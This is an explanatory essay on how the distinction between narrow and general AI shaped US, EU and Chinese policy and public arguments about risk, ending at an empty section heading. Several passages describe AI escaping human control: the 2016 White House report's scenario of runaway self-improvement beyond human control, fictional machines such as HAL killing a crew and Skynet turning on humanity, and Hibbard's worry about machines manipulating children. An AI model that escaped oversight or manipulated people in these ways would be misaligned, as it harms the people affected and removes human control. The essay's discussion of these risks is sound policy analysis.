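# How the distinction between narrow and general AI shaped regulation and arguments about risk

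## What do "narrow" and "general" AI mean, and where did the terms come from?

Narrow AI is software that does one task, or a few related ones. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. For decades every AI product on the market was narrow, and AGI existed only as a research goal or in fiction. Governments, lawyers and researchers relied on this distinction to decide what to regulate, who should pay for harm and which dangers could be dealt with later. By 2016 the White House was using it in official reports.

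A program that only plays chess is narrow by any definition. So is a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that reads CVs and marks each applicant "interview" or "reject". A chatbot that can play a passable game of chess and also sort the same CVs is harder to place, because doing many jobs is much less demanding than matching people at all of them, and the old vocabulary has no word for systems in between.

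### From general methods to single problems

The founders of the field drew no line between narrow and general AI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". Their list of problems included language, abstraction, creativity and self-improvement, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They used "artificial intelligence" to mean general intelligence. The Oxford English Dictionary credits the proposal with the first use of the term, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, which also points out that the proposal used it without quotation marks or explanation, as if the meaning were obvious.

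Two years later, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw made the most literal attempt at generality, a program they named the General Problem Solver (GPS). O'Reilly's *GPS*, a programming textbook chapter, describes their goal as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. Simon went further and announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create.

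GPS compared its current state with its goal. In one symbolic logic exercise, it had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". The program found a difference between the two expressions, such as R being on the left in one and on the right in the other. It then looked in a table that linked each kind of difference to operations that might remove it, in this case a rule for swapping the two halves. If the operation could not be applied yet, GPS took on the smaller goal of making it applicable. Then it compared again. Nothing in this procedure is specific to logic, so it could in principle also plan a journey.

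The loop's main limitation was that it needed information specific to each kind of task. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, divided the program into a core that dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators", and a separate part for each class of task, which held the relevant facts and rules of thumb. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory. The part for symbolic logic took another 2,100, and the part for the puzzle of missionaries and cannibals crossing a river took 900. This version had no other finished task parts. Even the river puzzle needed its own routine for making moves, because the format used for logic did not suit it. Newell mentioned "knowing about chess" as another example of task-specific knowledge, which a programmer would have had to write by hand.

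Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. By the early 1970s researchers could see that they had badly underestimated the problem, and their funding agencies wanted something useful. Many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's judgement in one field. Engineers interviewed doctors or other experts and wrote down their reasoning as hundreds of if-then rules. MYCIN, a 1970s system for diagnosing infections, used rules that carried probabilities. In a 1979 evaluation its recommendations were as good as or better than those of every physician in the comparison, but it had no use outside its field.

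The same thing happened with chess. Early researchers chose the game because they expected it to reveal how thinking works in general, and McCarthy later compared it to the fruit fly in genetics. Bill Benzon, in a comment on Language Log, repeats the reply that if geneticists had treated fruit flies the way AI researchers treated chess, we would have very fast flies and not much genetics. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits that criticism. It searched enormous numbers of positions on special hardware, which would not have helped it with an unrelated task such as reading a CV.

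### Searle's contrast: does the program have a mind?

The philosopher John Searle had meanwhile introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI", which sound like narrow and general AI but refer to views about what programs are, not types of software. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defined weak AI as the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI was the view that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", one that literally understands things.

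His test case was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burned one and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate the hamburger would answer no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could do the same because it held a representation of what people know about restaurants. Some enthusiasts concluded that the program understood the story.

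Searle asked his readers to imagine him locked in a room with batches of writing in Chinese, which he doesn't know, and a rulebook in English. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands out answers. With good enough rules, his answers match a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

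The best-known objection is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does understand Chinese. Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the rulebook and does all the work in his head. Nothing in the system now lies outside him, yet he still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Defenders of the objection say that a second subsystem inside him understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle thought this assumed what it needed to prove, since the only evidence for the second subsystem is that the answers are correct, and the dispute was about whether correct answers are enough for understanding.

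The number of tasks a program can do plays no part in Searle's argument, and this matters more for the history of "narrow" and "general" than his conclusion does. Schank's program was extremely narrow, yet its admirers still made the strong claim that it understood. If the man in the room also had rulebooks for chess and for screening CVs, he could do three jobs but would understand no more than before. Searle would have said that the chess program, the CV screener and the chatbot all lack understanding, but an applicant whom the chatbot wrongly rejects has little reason to care whether it understands.

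### How "AGI" and "narrow AI" got their names

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can replace a person in essentially any industrial or military operation. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. He wrote that such systems need not be modelled on the brain and "do not have to be 'conscious'".

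Under this definition, a machine qualifies if it can take a human's place in the work, regardless of what happens inside it, so Searle's question doesn't arise. Gubrud also doubted that real systems would reach the human level in a tidy way. He expected them to develop through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence", but most later users of the term dropped this reservation.

Few people noticed the paper, and the term was later coined again. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were preparing a book on broad, human-level AI and wanted a better title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which he knew would be controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel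 did not love it but preferred it to the other suggestions. Springer published the book under that title (in 2005, by his recollection), and he learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

The term "narrow" AI owes most to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005) quotes an essay he wrote for *Forbes* in August 2005, which defined "narrow" AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks" and "strong" AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. The word "narrow" may be a little older in this sense, since Goertzel remembers Kurzweil contrasting it with "strong" around the time the book needed a title.

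Kurzweil was answering people who thought AI had failed, and he did not mean "narrow" to play the technology down. His examples were software that diagnosed heart disease, landed aircraft, guided autonomous weapons and invested a trillion dollars' worth of funds. He wrote that if it all stopped at once, modern civilisation would grind to a halt. His definition also requires software to do a task at least as well as a competent person, a requirement that later usage dropped. By his definition, a CV screener that does worse than a competent recruiter is not narrow AI, though most policy writing would treat it as a typical example.

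Kurzweil took "strong" from Searle's pair and contrasted it with "narrow", which joined the question of whether a machine has a mind to the separate question of how broad its abilities are. Goertzel objected, partly because "strong AI" already had a philosophical meaning and partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly disparaging as a label for programs such as Deep Blue, which played chess very well, but the usage persisted. IBM's *What is strong AI?* explains strong AI as the ability to perform a variety of tasks equally well and then brings in the Chinese room, which has nothing to do with variety. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a text from the US Marine Corps University, treats strong AI, AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every relevant domain. By that definition, a machine exactly as capable as a person would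 not be AGI, although it would be under both Gubrud's and Kurzweil's definitions.

Goertzel, who spread the term AGI, also concedes that no real intelligence is totally general. He says every system is better at some problems than at others, and some systems are more general than others. If so, narrow and general are two ends of a scale. Yet in an interview with Nason, published as *Ben Goertzel*, he called AGI and narrow AI "qualitatively very different problems". The two remarks are compatible if finished systems differ in how general they are, but the research needed to make one general is of a different kind from the research that improves a chess engine.

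In the interview, he rejected a view he attributed to Marvin Minsky and Danny Hillis, that intelligence is "a lot of little things" which engineers could solve separately and then piece together. The disagreement mattered because most AI research of the day dealt with narrowly defined problems, as Goertzel observed in an article summarised by Proulx (2007). If solutions to such problems can be combined into general intelligence, today's narrow AI products are early parts of AGI; otherwise, a country could adopt narrow AI widely without getting any closer to AGI.

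### What fiction supplied

Most people encountered general AI in stories long before they heard the term. The phrase "artificial intelligence" may also have appeared in fiction first. A Language Log reader cites a 1951 pulp magazine story, published four years before the Dartmouth proposal, about a robot named Grag whose artificial intelligence was "equal to the human".

Three later characters established the popular image of AI. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), converses, plays chess with an astronaut, runs the mission and kills most of the crew. Minsky advised the production, and HAL was close to what researchers of the 1960s thought they could build by 2001. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network becomes self-aware and turns on humanity, using assassins that look like men. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (from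 1987), is benign and wants to be more human. In one episode, a hearing decides whether he is a person or his employer's property.

All three machines can do nearly anything a person can, and the stories also give them an inner life or a will of their own, and usually a human shape. Audiences therefore saw general ability and a mind presented together, though Searle and Gubrud each took care to separate them. A program that screens CVs can turn away thousands of qualified people without having any will of its own, but it seems harmless next to HAL, a murderous ship's computer, because it lacks HAL's mind and range of abilities.

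*Nanotechnology and International Security* describes the opposite danger from the one in these films. Gubrud mentioned the argument that machines might escape control, but his main worry was general AI that would follow orders, in the form of a war machine that needs no people and so "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance". Human soldiers and engineers get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse.

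### The working vocabulary

Because of chatbots, lawmakers and engineers needed a term for software that is plainly not narrow but may not be AGI. General-purpose AI (GPAI) is AI that performs many distinct tasks and can be built into many products. For example, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in 2022 could write a cover letter, translate it and discuss a chess opening, but it was liable to propose illegal moves in an actual game. It was general-purpose, but it did not match people at every kind of task. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* similarly argues that generative AI, software that produces text or images, does not have general intelligence just because it can generate content. Researchers have proposed rival tests and scores for establishing whether a system has reached AGI.

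Researchers at Stanford introduced a related term, "foundation model", in 2021. It means a model trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, and it covers most of what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model. The breadth comes largely from the training method. To build a CV screener, a company collects past applications that people have labelled "hired" or "not hired", and the program learns to predict only that label. Self-supervised training doesn't need such labels because the answers are already in the data. For example, a developer hides the next word in ordinary text and has the model predict it.

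Claude Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, played this game with his wife Mary and published the result in 1951. He picked a passage from a Raymond Chandler story and had her guess it letter by letter, telling her the right letter whenever she missed. She got 89 of 129 right, or 69 percent. Shannon argued that fluent speakers know an enormous amount about the statistics of their language without being aware of it.

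A language model plays the same game with words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training imposes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 1/2 and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over billions of passages. Some of those passages are annotated chess games or job applications, and predicting them well requires learning something about chess and hiring, although no engineer set either as a task. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns the predictor into a chatbot.

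The trained network is only part of what a customer uses. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and gathered more than 80 definitions from governments, standards bodies and other organisations, and found that many of them did not clearly separate "model" from "system". They propose that, for neural networks, a model consists of the architecture and the trained parameters, and a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. ChatGPT in 2023, for example, was a system built on the model GPT-3.5. A recruiter's dashboard that used the same model to rank applicants would be a different system.

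The difference has legal consequences. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT that year, it objected to the use of personal data to train GPT-3.5, but the restriction applied to the service. OpenAI added disclosures and the service came back. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may by then have been embedded in the model, where changes to the service could not affect them.

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A common estimate for language models is six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data, with two to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on roughly 300 billion fragments, so its training took about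 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in total. Kurzweil's *Forbes* essay instead gave a speed, putting the functional equivalent of a human brain at 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) calculations a second. If one of his calculations counts as one operation, a machine running at that speed would have needed about a year to train GPT-3. The Dartmouth proposal treated machine capacity as a lesser obstacle than programmers' skill, but several laws now use training compute to decide which models carry extra duties. Training compute is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but it does not measure how many tasks a model can do. A developer could use all 3 × 10²³ operations to train a model that only plays chess.

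## How did the distinction enter government documents, and what has become of it there?

The US government's working definitions of narrow and general AI date from October 2016, when the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. Fourteen months later, three senators copied the definitions into a bill. Ten years after the report, a president ordered the executive branch to call every AI system "Super Intelligence", a term the council had used only for hypothetical machines.

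### The 2016 report

In the council's definition, narrow AI "addresses specific application areas", such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI is "a notional future AI system" that behaves at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The council wrote of "apparently intelligent behavior", so, like Gubrud in 1997, it judged machines by what they do and did not address Searle's question about understanding. It also dropped Kurzweil's condition that a narrow system must equal a person at its task. The council called self-driving cars narrow even though they have to recognise pedestrians, guess where they will walk and plan a route, presumably because all of these tasks serve one use.

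The council wrote that "a broad chasm seems to separate" narrow from general AI, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had made "little headway". In the cover letter, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, judged it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence in the next 20 years, or by October 2036. The main text cited a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, but a footnote gave a range of expert opinion from 2030 to centuries away, so some experts expected general AI well within the 20 years.

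The council discounted early dates because AI had a long history of excessive optimism. Its main example was Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade; it took forty years. Such errors are a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts, but the most recent forecasts had been too cautious. The council itself noted that progress since about 2010 had surprised the experts. On a popular image recognition test, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent.

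The council made its technical case for the chasm in footnote 12. It described narrow AI as a set of separate problems, which engineers solved with a shared toolkit plus some algorithms written for each problem. Because every application seemed to need its own methods, nobody could "generalize" one solution into intelligence that worked everywhere. Newell had met the same obstacle in 1963, when the General Problem Solver needed a new hand-written part for each class of task.

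Two pages later, though, the council described machine learning as "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems", given data about them. Its example was a company that trains a program to catch fraud using past log-in attempts, each labelled fraudulent or not. The same procedure would produce a CV screener if the company used job applications instead of log-ins. So by 2016 the learning method was already general, and only the trained products were narrow. Footnote 12 explains why a log-in checker could not also screen CVs, but not why a model trained on data about many tasks at once would have to stay narrow.

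### Why general AI "should have little impact on current policy"

The council described how a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until machines were far beyond human understanding and control. At worst, people would go extinct. The council considered this runaway improvement far from certain and gradual progress just as plausible, but it did not rule out the danger. It concluded that "super-intelligent General AI" was a distant concern that should have little effect on policy at the time.

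The council's main argument for this was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems they could already see, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. On its face, this argument did not depend on the 20-year forecast, because if the same policies are right in both cases, officials don't need to settle how likely the fears are to be justified.

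Suppose a measure imposes a burden *c* whatever happens, and brings a benefit *B* only if the fears turn out to be justified, which has probability *p*. The measure is worth adopting when *pB* is greater than *c*, so deciding whether to adopt it requires an estimate of *p*. The council in effect claimed that hardly any such measures existed, because preventing ordinary harms would be reason enough for anything worth doing soon. That is believable for bias tests on CV screeners, but less so for, say, a duty to report the largest training experiments to the government, which would have prevented few ordinary harms in 2016.

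The argument also depends on the forecast because it covers only the "near-to-medium term". If the council had expected general AI in ten years, preparing for it would have been medium-term policy, and the two lists of policies would have differed. The argument is sound only if general AI is far off or preparation is quick, and the council argued only that general AI is far off.

The council's advice on regulation suited narrow AI products. It recommended starting from the rules that already applied to a product, checking whether they covered the risk that AI added, and adapting them where they did not. Its examples were self-driving cars and drones, which the Department of Transportation was already working on. The approach is sensible when a system has one application, because the application determines which agency is responsible. No single agency is obviously responsible for a chatbot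 that drafts contracts, answers medical questions and ranks job applicants.

### Hibbard and Bundy reply

Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought the council had badly misjudged the scale of the change. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) began by asking whether the promise of AI was comparable to the hookah, to mobile computing, or to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. The council had written that many people compared it to mobile computing. Hibbard chose life and the brain, and suspected that the officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

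He reasoned that minds have a physical basis, because mental behaviour correlates in detail with brain function, so engineers will eventually build brains as good as ours and then better ones. Human brains all have roughly the same intelligence, but he expected artificial ones to vary as much as buildings and ships do. The rich would buy the biggest, which would make them richer, and everyone else would drop out of the most important policy discussions because they could no longer follow the language. He also had a more immediate worry, that machines could easily manipulate children who learn to talk by talking with them.

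Hibbard gave no date for any of this and did not discuss the council's two definitions, so he left the 20-year forecast unchallenged. His argument for transparency was stronger. The council had recommended openness about how state and local AI systems make decisions when federal money pays for them. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of *all* advanced AI systems, backed by a government effort to detect powerful ones, like the monitoring of nuclear and biological weapons. The council had not proposed such a measure, though a person who took the fears seriously would adopt it at once.

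This is a good but imperfect counterexample to "almost exactly the same" policies. Hibbard's own example of what secrecy can hide was the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the wrongdoing was in narrow, trade-secret software in ordinary cars. If secrecy already did such damage there, the council had grounds to ask for more openness whatever it believed about superintelligence.

By contrast, Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, called the report balanced in *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017). He approved of the way it "wisely ignores" the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake people. He described the AI successes of the day as "idiot savants" and saw no sign that the disappointing progress in general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. He thought the nearer danger was that AI would disrupt work faster than society could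 readjust, possibly causing a period of mass unemployment that extended to the professions.

Bundy complained that the public didn't know the distinction. Before AI, he pointed out, every intelligent thing people had met, animal or human, was a general intelligence. A world-class Go program can't drive a car, but people naturally assume that anything that plays Go so well could at least cope with driving. The council wanted a public debate about AI, and Bundy thought people had to understand this point before they could sensibly debate the Singularity. He objected that the report had "nothing to say" on the matter. That was slightly unfair, because the council had warned against inferring much broader powers from skill at one task, though in a footnote that few members of the public would read. Researchers who set out to calm the public in those years also used the contrast between narrow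 and general AI.

### The definitions reach Congress

In December 2017 senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Edward Markey introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*. Its definition of narrow AI repeats the council's examples word for word and in the same order, from strategic games to image recognition. Like the council, the bill describes artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person. The senators' one real change was to replace the full range of cognitive tasks with "the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". A machine that could do all of a doctor's reasoning but could not comfort a frightened patient might be general AI under the council's definition but would not be under the senators'.

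The senators also took most of their broader definition of AI from the report. The council had summarised a popular textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts AI into systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. The senators dropped the systems that think rationally, kept the other three categories and left their examples nearly unchanged.

The bill's definitions of general and narrow AI would have made little difference to the work it assigned. It would have set up a committee with 19 voting members to advise the Secretary of Commerce on "artificial general intelligence and narrow artificial intelligence", and to report within 540 days. The committee's topics included jobs, education, bias, privacy, legal responsibility and rural communities, and none of them applied to only one kind of AI. The senators also gave the committee the power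 to rewrite the definitions.

Congress did not pass the bill. The 2018 defence authorisation act reused an edited version of the bill's definition of AI, without the entries for narrow and general AI. Federal law now mostly relies on the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, codified at *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have defined. This includes ChatGPT and a CV screener, which recommends whom to interview. It would also include a machine that matched people at everything, as long as people set its objectives.

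The Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan research to members of Congress, also drew the distinction, but more loosely. Its *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) described current technology as "narrow (or weak) AI", highly tailored to particular tasks. It defined "general (or strong) AI" as intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks, which most analysts thought unlikely for decades. Using "weak" and "strong" as synonyms for "narrow" and "general" reintroduced the confusion with Searle's terms. The definition also dropped the earlier requirement to match a person and replaced "the full range" of tasks with "a range".

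The same two-page overview also left out the chasm between narrow and general AI. It borrowed a history of AI in three waves from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The first wave was handcrafted knowledge, as in the expert systems of the 1980s. The second, from about 2000, was statistical learning from large data sets. In the third, systems would learn and reason as they met new tasks, "moving towards general AI". On that account, narrow AI is an earlier stage in the development of general AI, nearly the opposite of the argument in footnote 12.

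### Europe's expert group

In December 2018 the European Commission published *A definition of AI*, by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of outside experts it had appointed to advise it on AI ethics and policy. The experts called their account "a very crude oversimplification" of the state of the art, and the document opened with a notice that it was not an official Commission position. They gave no forecast, but they stated without qualification that "currently deployed AI systems are examples of narrow AI."

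They also wrote that early researchers had called the two kinds "weak" and "strong", which misstates what Searle meant by those terms. The mistake may have influenced their list of obstacles to general AI, which included common sense reasoning, self-awareness and a machine's ability to define its own purpose. But they defined a general system as one that can "perform most activities that humans can do", and that definition doesn't require self-awareness. A reader who took the list seriously would watch for a machine with an inner life, like HAL, and could overlook one that simply did most people's jobs.

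| Text | Narrow AI | General AI | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Addresses specific application areas | At least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks | Not for at least decades |
| Congressional Research Service, October 2017 | Highly tailored to particular applications or tasks | Intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks | Unlikely for decades |
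| U.S. Senate bill, December 2017 | Addresses specific application areas | At least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviours | "Notional future" |
| High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 | Performs one or a few specific tasks | Performs most activities that humans can do | No date |

These differences did not matter while every product was plainly narrow, but they do for a chatbot such as the ChatGPT of 2022. It could do more than a few tasks but far fewer than most human activities, so the European definitions do not cover it. The Congressional Research Service's wording, read literally, makes it general AI, which the agency's analyst almost certainly did not intend.

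The European experts, like the drafters in Congress, left the distinction out of the definition they recommended. They defined AI as systems that people design to pursue "a complex goal" by gathering data about their surroundings, interpreting it and choosing the best action. Norway's national AI strategy of January 2020 adopted a shortened version, in which AI systems interpret and process data and act on it to achieve a given goal. Neither definition mentions how broad a system's abilities are. In the AI Act of 2024, the EU attached duties to particular uses and, separately, to general-purpose models.

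### One Chinese phrase for two ideas

Chinese officials normally use one term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), for both "artificial general intelligence" and "general-purpose AI". *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general, in common use, or usable for many purposes. Its usual opposite is *zhuanyong*, special-purpose. In 2019 Tan Tieniu, a leading Chinese computer scientist, used the pair much as the White House had used "narrow" and "general". He wrote in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* that special-purpose systems such as Go programs had made breakthroughs, while *tongyong* AI was still at an early stage. He took the human brain as the model of a general system.

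ChatGPT made the phrase ambiguous in practice. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, for an "innovation ecosystem" and for the prevention of risks. The sentence is too short to show whether China's leaders meant AGI, and so endorsed the pursuit of machines that match people, or meant general-purpose AI, and so wanted Chinese companies to build good chatbots and the models behind them.

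A longer text from the Beijing city government, published the following month, supports both readings. Its measures to promote *tongyong* AI cover computing power, data, applications and regulation, and one heading refers to "large models and other" *tongyong* AI technology. Large models already existed, so the phrase there has to mean something like general-purpose AI. But the city also wanted researchers to explore "new paths" to *tongyong* AI, including robots that learn through a body and brain-inspired computing. This suggests a goal not yet reached, so AGI is the more natural translation there. A careful translator gives both renderings or keeps the Chinese. An English headline saying that China's leadership ordered a push for AGI in April 2023 gives only one of the meanings, and readers can't tell that there is another.

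### "Super Intelligence"

Until September 2026, "superintelligence" had much the same meaning in Washington as in the research literature: AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported on 22 September that President Trump had told the United Nations that US documents would use "super intelligence" for AI in general. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted the next day that this was "an existing term of art". A week later Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". AI companies signed a voluntary accord with a similar name the same day.

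The order covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes. The executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in any applicable setting, according to the text quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Agencies do not have to revise older regulations, contracts or grants.

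Trump's stated reason for the term "Super Intelligence" is close to a claim that AI is no longer narrow. The order says that today's frontier systems do much more than "imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". But its definition of "Super Intelligence" covers everything that section 9401 of the U.S. Code already counts as artificial intelligence, not only frontier systems. Trump's January 2025 order on AI, printed in the Federal Register (2025), had used the same definition for "AI". Even a CV screener, which automates one discrete aspect of human intelligence, now counts as Super Intelligence in federal correspondence. In 2016 the council had used almost the same word for the one kind of AI that it thought policy could mostly ignore.

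Very little changed at first for anyone bound by the law. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, advised companies that the practical problem was managing two terms, because federal agencies would write "SI" while statutes, state laws and contracts still used "AI", and the two might not match in every setting. Congress could make a larger change. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation with a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), expected this to affect the laws that authorise federal AI research and the standards work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A new definition with the old scope would change only the name, but if it covered only the most capable systems, simpler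 programs such as CV screeners could fall outside laws that now include them.

The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026, and by early December there was no public sign that Kratsios had delivered the draft. He had to submit it only to the president, so he may have met the deadline without anyone outside the White House knowing. The borrowed definition still applied on 6 December, when *Newsweek* looked at how agencies were coping.

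Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied, but several mixed the two terms. The State Department's formal instructions went further than most. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported that an internal cable extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged. Yet the department's page on Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen the supply chain for AI, called it the "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed had "AI" in their names.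 These pages do not show defiance, since the order sets no date by which agencies must switch, as Inside the Suits observed, and a project's name is hard to change after the award.

The new name has not spread much outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and even Trump's own party has been slow to change. EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026) reported a *Washington Post* analysis that found "super intelligence" in only one in 12 of a sample of recent posts by Republican politicians. Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026) reported that some experts consider the term "more aspirational than accurate". Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and in early December he insisted that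 his term was much more accurate.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". That excludes most existing AI, which the president's usage includes. In writing, capital letters and a space help to distinguish the president's term from the industry's, which is usually written "superintelligence", but the two sound the same in a speech or a hearing. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. He meant machines more capable than people, but as the executive branch uses the term, his ban would also cover software that sorts CVs.

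## How was the distinction used to reassure the public, and did the reasoning hold?

In 2016 and 2017 several prominent AI researchers told the public not to worry about machines taking over. They rarely set out their reasoning step by step, but most of it fits one argument:

1. Today's AI is narrow.
2. Only general AI could escape human control.
3. Progress on narrow AI does not lead to general AI.
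4. So there is nothing to fear for decades.

The White House's 2016 report reached much the same conclusion for officials. The researchers were mostly answering journalists, who kept asking about killer robots.

### What the researchers said

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). Its panel of 17 experts considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. They described AI technologies as "highly tailored to particular tasks" and wrote that each application typically took years of specialised research. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own or was likely to soon. They also worried that public fear could drive AI development underground, which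 would hamper work on making it safe.

The panel went further in its overview, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The physicist Max Tegmark called that claim controversial in an article that the website gotcha! reposted. In the same article, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, agreed that the threat was not imminent but questioned whether the panel's outlook was too rosy. The public received a simpler version. Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us* told readers they could "take a breath", at least for the time being.

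Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known comparison. He told a San Francisco conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes a longer version from 2015, in which Ng granted that people might one day be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars but said that working on the problem now would not be productive. He drew the distinction between narrow and general AI explicitly in an interview for Stanford News' *Stanford's Robot Makers*. He said that almost all recent projects were specialised, and that general intelligence, which made people picture evil robots, might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

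Two members of the Stanford panel also made the case separately. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, told Inverse that programmers would first have to turn "narrow, highly engineered systems" such as AlphaGo, the Go program, into a system that worked across a broad range of tasks. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the mistake of assuming that a machine that performs a task has the competence of a person who can do the same. Captioning programs of the time could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park", but they couldn't say roughly how far a Frisbee flies or whether you can eat one, as a person could.

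### Was AI narrow, and was narrowness a protection?

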